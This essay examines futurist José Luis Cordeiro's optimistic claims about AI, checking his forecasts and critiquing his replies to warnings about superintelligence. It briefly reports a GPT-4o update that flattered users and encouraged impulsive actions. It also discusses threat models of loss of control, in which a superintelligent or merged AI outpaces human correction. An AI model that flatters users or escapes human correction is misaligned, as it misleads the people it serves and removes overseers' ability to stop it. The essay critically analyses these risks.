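# José Luis Cordeiro on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence

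## Who is José Luis Cordeiro, and what does he expect from AI?

José Luis Cordeiro (born in Caracas in 1962) is a Venezuelan-Spanish engineer, economist and futurist. He expects artificial intelligence to match human intelligence by about 2029 and far exceed it by 2045, and he says he is not worried. Many AI researchers think that machines far more intelligent than humans could cause human extinction. Cordeiro has given his reasons mostly in lectures and short interviews, many of them in Spanish, and some of these survive only in summaries by journalists or organisers.

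Cordeiro trained as a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *Jose Cordeiro on Longevity and Cryonics Summit* (Danaylov, 2017), his thesis there modelled the dynamics of NASA's planned Freedom space station. He also holds an MBA from the French business school INSEAD and a doctorate from Universidad Simón Bolívar in Caracas, and he worked for years in and around the oil industry. He was founding faculty and energy adviser at Singularity University, a training organisation in Silicon Valley. In March 2016 he told Kohler, who interviewed him for the University of St. Gallen's student magazine *prisma*, that the name was misleading because the organisation granted no degrees and its longest programmes ran for three months. He thought of it as more of a business accelerator. His work there was on solar power, and he speaks about AI as a futurist.

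His other posts are in futures research and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. He has chaired the Venezuelan node of the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, and served as vice-chair of Humanity+, a transhumanist association. Danaylov also lists him as a director of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to help humanity survive catastrophic risks. His best-known book, *La muerte de la muerte*, appeared in Spanish in 2018. The English edition, *The Death of Death* (Cordeiro and Wood, 2023), presents death as a disease that medicine has yet to defeat. His co-author, David Wood, helped found the smartphone software company Symbian and takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Cordeiro does. Estebaranz Escribano (2020) reviewed the Spanish edition warmly in *La ciencia del transhumanismo*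 but doubted its timetable, comparing the end of ageing to a nuclear breakthrough that is always close and never comes.

Cordeiro uses *singularity* to mean the point at which artificial intelligence reaches and then passes human intelligence. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and also the degree to which they do. People who worry about superintelligence mostly worry that it will arrive before anyone has solved alignment, so that no one can correct or stop it.

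### Dates from Ray Kurzweil

Kohler asked Cordeiro whether he agreed with the timeline of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author who co-founded Singularity University. Cordeiro replied that he worked with Kurzweil, had translated his books into Spanish and was "120% Kurzweilian". He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that by 2045 a device would be "smarter than all of humanity combined". He thought 2029 was a late estimate. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best players that month, earlier than most people had expected.

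Both dates come from Kurzweil. The author's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer* traces the prediction of human-level machines by 2029 to his books of 1999 and 2005. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the bet he made on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who held that no computer would pass the test by 2029. Cordeiro has always been open about Kurzweil's influence. CogX's *Jose Cordeiro*, a speaker biography from a technology festival, describes his forecasts as "in line with" Kurzweil's and adds the one he is best known for, that death will be optional by 2045. AI comes first in the list of technologies that are supposed to bring this about.

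Cordeiro is less precise than Kurzweil about what happens when. Kurzweil reserves the word "singularity" for 2045 and treats 2029 as a milestone on the way. In *El futuro de la tecnología y la tecnología del futuro*, a lecture at the Universidad Continental in Huancayo, Peru, Cordeiro (2014) defined the singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence reaches the human level and placed it between 2029 and 2045. In a Madrid lecture of February 2016, which the Rafael del Pino Foundation's *Towards the Singularity* (2016) summarises, he put it at around 2040 and said machines would surpass people as well as match them. This imprecision matters for the question of danger because controlling a machine that equals one person is very different from controlling one that outthinks everyone together, and his own dates put the two sixteen years apart.

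He also expects these machines to do more than calculate. He spoke to Kohler of "new life forms", post-humans who would be humanity's descendants and "in a way" humanity itself. In 2019 the Argentine newspaper La Nación summarised another of his Madrid lectures in *Inteligencia artificial, robots y algo más*. According to that summary, an AI past the singularity could have ideas and feelings of its own. He thinks people will have begun to merge with the machines by then.

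In an interview given on the Huancayo trip and reposted by the Peruvian site Lampadia, Cordeiro explained those years by saying that machines will think as people do once computers have more transistors than the brain has neurons. The date may still turn out right, but this comparison gives little reason to believe it. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and in 2019 the company Cerebras unveiled a single chip with 1.2 trillion transistors, which did not make any machine think like a person. Transistor counts measure hardware, and much of the progress since then has depended on how people train the software that runs on it.

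### Thirty steps

Cordeiro's main argument for expecting all this soon is that people think linearly while technology grows exponentially. He has a standard illustration of this, which he used in Huancayo in 2014 and in Madrid in 2019.

Take thirty steps of one metre each and you have walked thirty metres. Now make every step twice as long as the one before: 1 metre, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. After *n* steps the total is 2ⁿ − 1 metres. For thirty steps that comes to 1,073,741,823 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres. The Earth is about 40,000 kilometres around, so the walker has circled it 26 times and is well into another lap. (The printed Huancayo lecture garbles the series as 1, 4, 8, 10, 16, 32, and La Nación has 26 times the Earth's *diameter*. Only doublings and the circumference give his answer.)

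After ten steps the walker is about a kilometre from the start, and after twenty-five has still not gone round the Earth once. The thirtieth step alone covers half the total distance. Someone watching the first twenty steps could reasonably conclude that not much was happening, and this is Cordeiro's point about AI.

The thirty-step example works as a lesson about intuition, but it works as a forecast only if the doubling continues for all thirty steps and the thing doubling is intelligence. In Huancayo, Cordeiro's evidence was the growth of computer storage, from cards holding a kilobyte to drives holding terabytes, and the falling price of reading a human genome. Both are real exponential trends, but neither measures intelligence, and he did not explain how to get from these trends to intelligence.

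The example also concerns only speed. It doesn't show what goals a very capable machine will have or whether anyone will be able to stop it. A person who fears AI can use the same arithmetic to argue for acting early. If half the distance comes in the last step, people who wait for visible trouble will have very little time left to act.

Cordeiro's own method allows for that thought. In the Huancayo lecture he ranked four attitudes to the future, from worst to best: ignoring it like an ostrich, reacting like a firefighter once something is burning, preparing like a person who buys insurance, and creating the future one wants. For him, the last includes looking at good and bad scenarios and working out how to reach the good ones. The published text, however, has no bad scenario for AI.

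### How his dated forecasts have fared

Some of his dates have now passed, or nearly so, which allows a check.

Cordeiro's prediction about the Turing test has held up best. In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the real person. These results came four years before Cordeiro's deadline, which he had described as late.

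Later work has found similar results. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), 3,824 participants found GPT-5's answers harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's. Familiarity with language models doesn't seem to help much either. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses transcripts from a three-party test by Jones and Bergen. In that test, 284 people each completed eight rounds, and neither age, self-reported knowledge of language models, nor frequent chatbot use was consistently associated with better guesses.

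There is no single version of the Turing test. People often cite a threshold of five minutes and 70%, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that those numbers come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. His actual criterion was whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a machine as they did when a man was pretending to be a woman. Kurzweil and Kapor bet on a much harder version, in which three judges each question every candidate for two hours. Barnett (2020) posted a question about that bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and forecasters have put the chance of a machine passing in time at 85%. Cordeiro's forecast has therefore come true for the short version of the test and looks likely to come true for the long one.

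*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) repeats the common criticism that the Turing test is a limited proxy for general intelligence, and the results of Jones and Bergen's experiment support it. GPT-4o, when given no persona to play, fooled people 21% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, fooled them 23% of the time, though no one thinks it is more intelligent than GPT-4o. Passing the test is good evidence that machines can imitate people in conversation, but Cordeiro's larger claim that they will match human abilities in general needs other evidence.

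His forecasts outside computing have gone less well. In Huancayo he expected that within ten years a machine would read a human genome in one minute for ten dollars. The price did fall sharply, from the billion dollars he quoted for the first genome to the roughly $100 that sequencing companies were advertising by 2024, but the fastest laboratories still needed hours. He also thought that within the same decade scientists would probably have mice that live a thousand years, which no one could have confirmed in that time.

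His prediction of free internet for the whole planet did worse. He told his Huancayo audience that Google had promised it by 2020, using balloons in the stratosphere, and might need only three or four years. In the interview that Lampadia reposted, he added that Facebook planned to do the same with drones. According to La Nación's account of the 2019 lecture, he still expected free universal internet in "three or four years", the same estimate as in 2014. Facebook stopped building its drones in 2018, and Google's parent company closed the balloon project in 2021. Satellites now offer a connection across much of the world, but for a monthly fee. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that more than two billion people were still offline in 2025.

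The same article contains the most striking failed prediction, that in five years there would be no more paraplegics because information systems would identify and cure such conditions. The article is a summary and attributes this claim only with a vague "as they indicated", so the wording may not be Cordeiro's. If he did say it, he was predicting this for 2024. Experimental implants have since allowed a small number of paralysed people to stand and walk with support, but there is no general cure for spinal cord injury, and millions of people live with such injuries.

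Forecasts about what computers can do have therefore held up much better than forecasts about medicine or infrastructure. A better language model reaches millions of users within days of its release, while a balloon network has to pay for itself and a spinal treatment has to go through years of human trials. Faster chips don't speed up either one. Cordeiro should also get less credit for these forecasts, since the successful date was Kurzweil's and the failed internet date was Google's.

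Cordeiro's prediction of a machine smarter than all of humanity combined is a forecast about computing, where his dates have done well. The cures and free services that are meant to make its arrival welcome are the kind of forecast that has run late. If this pattern continues, the machine could arrive before the benefits, which is awkward for an optimist.

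## What does he say when interviewers raise the warnings of Hawking and Musk?

In December 2014 the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about the new software he was using to communicate. *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?* (Dowe, 2014) explains that the software predicted his next words from the ones he had used before, much as a phone does. Hawking answered that full artificial intelligence could mean the end of the human race, a remark that La Nación carried in Argentina. He had in mind a machine that could redesign itself faster and faster, because each version would be better than the last at designing the next, while humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete.

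Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was giving similar warnings by then. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* quotes him calling AI "the biggest existential threat" to humanity. In March 2018, according to Protothema's *Elon Musk* (2018), he told an audience at the South by Southwest festival that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Hawking said in a speech in Lisbon that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst, and that "we just don't know" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*). He accepted that the benefits might be enormous, so listing them does not answer his warning.

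Interviewers have asked Cordeiro about the dangers of AI several times. Only Nick Gillespie, of the American libertarian magazine Reason, raised Musk's warning, and nobody in the exchanges below mentioned Hawking. Two of Cordeiro's clearest answers came months before Hawking spoke to the BBC. All of them came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't show how he views developments since then. His timetable, at least, has stayed the same. The Millennium Project's *José Cordeiro in Peru* (2024) describes a talk he gave in Lima that July on immortality and a singularity by 2045.

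### "Not to replace us"

The subject came up as early as January 2012, when Danaylov interviewed Cordeiro for 48 minutes on his podcast. Danaylov lists "our chances of surviving the technological singularity" and the importance of optimism among the topics, but his written summary does not give Cordeiro's view of those chances. Danaylov's favourite line from the interview was that the world is "just half full" but getting fuller.

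Cordeiro's lecture to the education committee of the Brazilian Senate on 2 April 2014 is much better documented, in the official transcript, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 8ª Reunião Extraordinária da Comissão de Educação, Cultura e Esporte* (2014). After the lecture, the chairman, Senator Cyro Miranda, read out some prepared questions. He asked whether AI would make human intelligence obsolete, whether scientists worried that the creators might be subjugated by their creatures, and whether it was time for parliaments to debate the ethics of relations between humans and robots.

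Cordeiro said that AI would complement, expand and improve human intelligence, not replace it, and that people were creating these technologies "to work with us". He agreed that the ethical, political and legal questions were very deep and needed discussion, and said Singularity University taught a course on them. He said there were always problems and people had to prepare for them, but he was positive. He never said whether AI might subjugate its creators, and within a minute he had returned to the subject of free internet for the whole planet.

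He had spoken of a "dark side of the force" in the lecture. He illustrated this with NASA's photograph of the Earth at night, in which South Korea is bright and North Korea is dark. They were the same Koreans, he said, but one country had science and education and the other did not. The danger he meant was that some people would miss out on technology. He closed by repeating the popular claim that the Chinese word for *crisis* combines danger and opportunity, but he discussed only the opportunity.

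Cordeiro also didn't make clear at the hearing who should prepare. He praised the Chilean Senate for setting up a permanent committee on the future, on the grounds that new technologies need regulation and state intervention. But later that afternoon he told the Brazilian senators that government would become more and more irrelevant.

During Cordeiro's trip to Huancayo, a Peruvian interviewer asked him more bluntly whether it would be dangerous for the human species if machines did everything and even thought like people. "Para nada" (not at all), Cordeiro replied. He said machines would complement our lives rather than replace us, as a mobile phone does when it connects someone to the internet, and inventions would make people more productive. Lampadia's copy of the interview is undated but probably dates from mid-2014. In it, Cordeiro mentions that Google had tested its internet balloons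 in Brazil a few weeks earlier, and the journal that printed his Huancayo lecture received the text on 2 August that year.

Cordeiro's reply that AI will "complement" people is a reasonable answer to the worry that it will replace them at work, since many people do get more done with a phone or a language model. But it doesn't address loss of control, which is a different worry. The Peruvian interviewer had asked about danger to the species, and Senator Miranda had asked about subjugation.

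A phone complements its owner because it has no aims of its own and the owner can turn it off, but the machines Cordeiro predicts are different. He told the senators that robots would have feelings and want their rights, and that their abilities would be almost human within ten years and superhuman afterwards. He added that the South Korean Senate was discussing whether those rights should be superior to human rights. (South Korea has no senate, but its government commissioned a charter of robot ethics in 2007, which may be what he was thinking of.) A robot that can demand rights can also refuse an instruction, and if it deserves those rights, turning it off is a moral problem as well as a technical one.

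Even a machine that complements people can be difficult to control. One of Cordeiro's examples was Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He expected it to read every medical book in every language and to know more medicine than all human doctors together. Doctors could work alongside such a system, but it would know things that none of them knew, so they could not easily check its advice and would have to trust it or ignore it.

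When Cordeiro said that people are creating these technologies to work with them, he was describing what the designers intend. He did not discuss alignment, so he gave no reason to expect the designers to succeed.

### Human stupidity

Gillespie interviewed Cordeiro in 2017 at FreedomFest, a libertarian conference in Las Vegas. In *How to End Human Stupidity*, Reason's condensed version of their conversation, Gillespie asks whether he worries at all about negative consequences of the singularity. Cordeiro answers that bad outcomes are always possible and people should be ready for them, but that AI does not worry him: "The problem is not artificial intelligence, the problem is human stupidity." He says that people need to enhance their intelligence and that AI will help them do it.

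Cordeiro therefore does not deny that things can go wrong, but he does deny that AI is the source of the trouble. Many people who know the field have said similar-sounding things. When Hawking gave his warning in 2014, the French philosopher and AI specialist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia called it excessive and said that the danger was above all the human user (ensegundos.do, 2014). An essay in Letras Libres (2024) tells readers who fear extinction to worry instead about climate change, nuclear weapons, a meteorite or human stupidity. In an interview, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (del Castillo, 2026), the head of AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre said that AI is not going to kill us all and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions.

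Ganascia and Canton's argument differs from Cordeiro's, however. If the danger is people misusing AI, then it grows as AI becomes more capable, because there is more to misuse. Cordeiro thinks more capable AI will make people less stupid, so the danger will shrink. An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2017) used almost the same words as Cordeiro to reach the opposite conclusion. It raised the question of whether we should worry more about merging intelligent machines with human stupidity than with human intelligence.

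Human stupidity is better understood as one of the causes of AI risk than as a competing danger. People choose what to train a system to do, how long to test it, when to release it and what to let it control. Foolish people can get any of these decisions wrong, and so can sensible people in a hurry. The nuclear weapons on the Letras Libres list are dangerous largely because people might use them stupidly, and that is no reason to stop worrying about them. Cordeiro's belief that people are stupid should therefore make him more worried about them building something smarter than all of humanity combined.

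A better version of his reply is that AI might improve human judgement quickly enough for people to handle the more powerful AI that follows. A doctor with a good second opinion makes fewer mistakes, and a government with good advice might too. This could happen, but only if the help arrives before the danger and the advice is honest. An adviser much cleverer than its users can correct their errors, but it can also mislead them without their noticing. Expecting AI to cure human stupidity therefore assumes that someone has already solved a large part of alignment.

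### Musk's money and Google's judgement

Gillespie then brought up Musk's recent warnings. "Maybe he wants to get people scared here on planet Earth," Cordeiro said, so that everyone would go to Mars. He may have been joking. But Musk seems to have wanted to go to Mars partly because he was afraid of AI himself. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* that spring that Musk had once told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, that people needed a colony on Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

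People still suspect the motives of those who give these warnings. *Un experto en IA explica en Onda Cero el objetivo* (Portillo, 2026) reports that the heads of the main AI companies called in September 2026 for the technology's growth to slow down. Onda Cero, a Spanish radio station, asked in its coverage whether the danger was real or the companies were manoeuvring for control. The question is fair because a company that is already ahead could benefit from rules that hold back the others. But a person with a selfish reason for giving a warning may still be right. Cordeiro's guess about Mars also doesn't apply to Hawking's warning, because Hawking had no rocket business.

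More seriously, Cordeiro said that Musk had just started Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and was investing in AI himself, "so I guess he's not too worried."

Musk had already explained that he invested in AI because he was worried about it. In 2014 he said that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on what was happening in them, and that "we must make sure the consequences are good and not bad", in ensegundos.do's Spanish version of his words. He gave a similar reason for Neuralink, saying that people with a fast connection between their brains and computers would have a better chance of keeping up with AI. He kept warning about AI after founding Neuralink. The speech about nuclear weapons came eight months after Cordeiro's interview, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he saw a 20% chance of annihilation. By then he had been running his own AI company,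 xAI, for almost two years.

Someone can build AI and still fear it. Musk might think that other people will build it anyway and that he would do it more safely. He might also think an 80% chance of a wonderful future is worth the risk. An investor in AI keeps much of the profit if it goes well, while everybody shares the loss if it goes badly. Investment is therefore good evidence that someone expects to make money, but weak evidence of how dangerous they think the technology is.

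Cordeiro has some grounds for doubting Musk. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. But people who worry about AI don't need to rely on him.

Cordeiro's other evidence was that Musk was a friend of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who were "betting everything on artificial intelligence". He concluded, "I think Google knows what it is doing." But the friendship does not show that Musk was relaxed about AI. By Musk's account, he and Page fell out because Page did not take AI safety seriously and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans against future machines. Musk has said this quarrel was one reason he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Page has not given his side at any length.

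Some of the people at Google who understood the technology best did not share Cordeiro's confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's chatbots, left the company in 2023 to speak about the dangers. He had suddenly changed his mind about how soon machines would be more intelligent than people, and Fortune (2023) quotes him asking, "How do we survive that?" Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research, stayed, but that May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anyone who trusts Google's judgement should give some weight to his.

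Google is no longer the only company that matters here, and others have had problems too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its tests before the release had looked good. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. This counts partly in Cordeiro's favour, because OpenAI admitted the mistake and corrected it quickly. But OpenAI had not intended the flattery, and it recognised the problem only after the public had started using the model. A machine far more intelligent than its makers may not be as easy to withdraw as a chatbot.

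Cordeiro argued that the people building AI know best, but some of them have doubts about their employers. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks went as far as loss of control and human extinction, and that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. The signatories could be wrong, but they had worked at these laboratories and Cordeiro has not.

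The companies carry on partly because they are competing. Julio Gonzalo, a professor at Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, told Portillo's station that there is a race for superintelligence. Even if Google does know what it is doing, that may not be enough, because a company can understand the danger and still hurry if it expects a rival to overtake it when it slows down.

### Are robots only frightening in the West?

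Cordeiro also has a cultural explanation for why people worry. He told the Brazilian senators that people in the West "unfortunately" think robots are bad, and he blamed films like *The Terminator*. (His word was *malucos*, Portuguese for "crazy", which he used throughout the hearing to mean "bad".) He said that whether robots are good or bad "depends on where you live", and that they were good in Japan, where he had lived for three years, but probably bad in Brazil. Japanese, Chinese and Korean companies were working on robots, he said, and robots helped people there when they had a problem. La Nación's summary of his 2019 lecture in Madrid includes the same argument, with *RoboCop* as the Western example.

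This is partly true. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea, the lowest share in the survey. Brazil was among the most worried countries, as Cordeiro had told the senators.

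The survey fits the other half of his claim less well. Mainly excited people were not the largest group in any country, so low fear in South Korea does not mean that Koreans simply see AI as good. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, such as chatbots and customer service. Someone can be relaxed about those and still worry about a superintelligence, or the other way round.

Surveys like this can help predict how quickly a country will adopt AI, what its voters will tolerate and how closely its people will watch the machines they use, but not what a machine will do. A model with the same training and instructions does not become safer when a company moves it from São Paulo to Seoul. If Koreans have had good experiences with robots, that is evidence about those robots, but very weak evidence about machines far more intelligent than any that people have used. A country that trusts its machines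 may also check them less carefully.

The argument also assumes that people who fear AI are imagining evil robots. A teacher raised this with Hawking in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, republished by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. He said his classes always ended up having "The Terminator Conversation", and complained that the media presented Hawking's and Musk's views as a belief in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that this was a misunderstanding and said the real risk was competence, not malice. He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared it to an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. A Japanese audience that has never thought of robots as villains would have the same reason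 to worry about this as a Brazilian one.

South Korea has in fact taken precautions. Since January 2026, its AI Basic Act has required developers of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce the risks those systems pose.

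## Would merging with machines remove the danger?

Cordeiro's fullest answer to the fear of losing control is that people will merge with the machines. Implants or tiny devices would join human brains to AI, forming one thinking system. He described this merger to Kohler at a student conference in St. Gallen on 18 March 2016, in an interview Kohler published in *prisma* as "Robots will inherit the earth, BUT…". Kohler said he was excited about robots too, but he asked harder questions than the Brazilian senators or Gillespie did.

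### "By humans for humans"

Kohler pointed out that a person with AI attached would still be limited by whatever human structures the person kept, while a pure AI would have no such limits. He asked whether a post-human future could have a human part.

Cordeiro replied that all this technology "is developed by humans for humans" and was not an invasion of Martians. He had similarly concluded in El Mundo's *La tecnología nos hará inmortales* (2015) that AI makes us more human because it is developed "by and for us".

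He then told Kohler that nanobots, robots small enough to operate inside the brain, would connect people's brains to the cloud. He called the part in the cloud an "exocortex", an outer layer of thought, and the "third half of our brain". He said the enhanced people of the post-human age would have much more life, intelligence, abilities, "love and empathy". He expected some people, such as the Amish, to refuse, especially for religious reasons. They would stay behind, "and that is their right", while most of humanity, led by East Asia, moved forward.

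These points amount to an argument about safety, though Cordeiro did not present them as one. If people and machines are a single system, there is no separate machine to take control from people. And if that system has more empathy than people have now, it should treat everyone else well.

Cordeiro gave no reason for expecting the extra empathy. Kurzweil did, in a November 2016 conversation that La Nación published in Spanish as *¿La inteligencia artificial es una realidad virtuosa?*. He said that the finest human emotions sit at the top of a hierarchy in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. He said that connecting it to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud would add more levels, making people funnier and better at expressing love. But he also said that people have old motives for aggression and conquest, and extra brainpower could serve those too. He accepted that the existential dangers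 of these technologies are real, though he thought people had the means to overcome them. Cordeiro, the "120% Kurzweilian", sounds less cautious than Kurzweil on this point.

It is also unclear what Cordeiro means by a merger. In Huancayo in 2014, he said that scientists were already connecting brains to computers and would have artificial brains within some years. La Nación's summary of his 2019 lecture mentions an "additional brain" that will be part of the human one. (It names a company called AdCortex as working on this, which may be a mishearing of *exocortex*.) But he told Fanjul (2015), for an article in the Spanish magazine *BuenaVida*, that post-humans would run partly on silicon, which suits space travel better than carbon chemistry does, and that there would be an explosion of new intelligent life forms. A person with an implant is still human, but a silicon being may have no human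 part, in which case the merger offers no protection against it.

### Brain implants in 2026

A merger can protect people from superintelligence only if it comes first. Kurzweil expects machines to reach the human level by 2029, but he doesn't expect nanobots to connect brains to the cloud until the 2030s. So even if everything goes to plan, people will spend some years alongside machines as intelligent as they are before they can merge with them.

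Existing brain implants do much less than an exocortex would. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Musk's company. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about it, which has changed his life by letting him browse, send messages and play chess. Vance also writes of AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the implant does. Software interprets the signals from his motor cortex, but Arbaugh does his own thinking, and when he wants to ask a chatbot something he has to type the question.

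In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the company had worked with just over thirty participants by then. The implant remains experimental and does not restore movement or natural speech.

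China has more patients. Its regulator approved an invasive implant for sale in March 2026, and in July China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a patient in Shanghai had become the first person in the world to receive a commercially approved one. The device drives an air-powered glove that lets some people with spinal injuries in the neck grasp things. By mid-November, about 120 people in China had lived with some kind of implant for more than a month, and doctors had written twelve commercial prescriptions for the approved device, according to the Chinese trade report *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (科技区角, 2026).

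In the same year, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they could do a day's programming on their own. AI is well ahead of the technology for connecting people to it.

An exocortex would also have to send thoughts into the brain, but today's implants mostly pick up what a person intends to do and pass it to a computer. Cochlear implants and the stimulators for Parkinson's disease do send signals inwards, but these carry sound or calm a tremor. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials for controlling devices and decoding words, while its trial for restoring sight, which would send images in, has not begun. All three are for people with severe impairments. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, so far only a patent, in which neurons grown outside the body would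 settle into the brain and allow both reading and writing.

Healthy people would also need a good reason to let a surgeon open their skulls. Tu (2026) reviewed the published evidence in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* and found small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients, incomplete long-term follow-up, and reports of wound and neurological complications. Tu advises against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

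Cordeiro could use his thirty steps to answer that implants may be on step eight or nine, where exponential growth is still hard to notice, and that AI could help engineers design much better ones. This is possible, although human trials would still take years. But if a very capable AI designs the device that connects people to it, that AI will exist before the merger, and it would have to be aligned before people could trust it inside their heads.

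### Who would be in charge of a merged mind?

If the connection works, Kohler's question about the human part is partly about speed. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, imagined artificial minds that think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research and a former teacher of Cordeiro's at MIT, welcomed this prospect. But at that speed, if the human part of a merged mind takes one second to object to a plan, the machine part has had the equivalent of eleven and a half days to proceed with it, and it has the equivalent of about nine hundred years while the human part sleeps for eight hours.

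Memory is another difficulty. Minsky cites a review of experiments in which people read, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later had their memory tested. They never took in more than about two bits a second for long (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Twelve hours a day at that rate for a hundred years comes to around three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. An exocortex could store everything else, but its owner would then rely on it for nearly all of what "they" knew.

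The slower part may still keep control. The owner of a company can direct thousands of people without following most of what they do. Kurzweil offered a better comparison in the conversation that La Nación published. He said that an old part of the brain still supplies our basic motivations, while the newer and much cleverer neocortex works out what to do about them. If the neocortex can serve a simpler part of the brain, perhaps a still cleverer layer in the cloud could serve both.

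This is the best argument for the merger, but the neocortex had advantages that an exocortex would lack. It evolved together with the older brain, in the same body, and it dies if that body dies. A company would train the exocortex and run it on its own computers. An update like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2025, which made its chatbot flatter users, would then change part of the customer's mind, and other people might notice before the customer did. The neocortex hasn't entirely served the older brain's purposes either. People use contraception, which satisfies an old drive while defeating the purpose for which it evolved. Kurzweil's own example was that his neocortex turns the urge for conquest into books and lectures. That is an improvement, but it shows that a cleverer layer can keep a motive and direct it toward a quite different goal.

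An exocortex with its own goals therefore needs alignment as much as a separate machine does. If it has no goals and only waits for instructions, its owner stays in charge but slows it down. Somebody else can run the same AI without a human attached and get answers sooner. Cordeiro's merger would not prevent this, and for 2045 he forecasts a "device" rather than a merged person.

### Those who stay behind

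When Cordeiro compared unenhanced people with the Amish, he did not say who would enforce their rights against neighbours more intelligent than any lawyer they hired. The Amish have done well in the United States. Their population there doubles about every twenty years, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But they have that right because American courts enforce it, and the Americans around them are no more intelligent than they are.

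Some who share Cordeiro's hopes have been blunter. El Mundo reports that Kurzweil and others of his philosophy expect post-humans to dominate everyone else. Albert Cortina, a lawyer, and Miquel-Ángel Serra, a biologist, who edited a Spanish book on post-humans, told Fanjul that only elites might get the technology, leaving humanity to evolve at two speeds. Fanjul reports Kurzweil's answer that mobile phones and the internet have reached even the poorest countries. If brain links become as cheap as phones, that would help people who want one and can't afford it, but not the people Cordeiro was talking about, who don't want one.

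Cordeiro had mentioned in his speech that people share about 99% of their genes with chimpanzees. Kohler said that chimpanzees still make no strategic decisions and, like all other animals, depend on humans, who caused the sixth mass extinction instead of creating a paradise for them. Kohler also asked whether there might be a conflict over resources, and whether an AI could have better uses for them than giving people the best possible lives.

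Cordeiro replied that the Earth, its solar system and its galaxy are tiny, while the universe is full of possibilities, so "I don't think that there has to be a competition for resources." He quoted Minsky, who had died a few weeks earlier, as saying that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be us and we will be them." He then asked whether, even without a merger, Kohler would like more or less intelligence on the planet, and whether he would want his children to be more or less intelligent than he was. Cordeiro said the post-humans would be our descendants and, in a way, would be us, and he concluded, "Therefore, I wish them the best."

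Later, while discussing immortality, he added that the raw materials in a human body cost about a hundred dollars. He gave the low cost of building people as another reason why there is no lack of resources.

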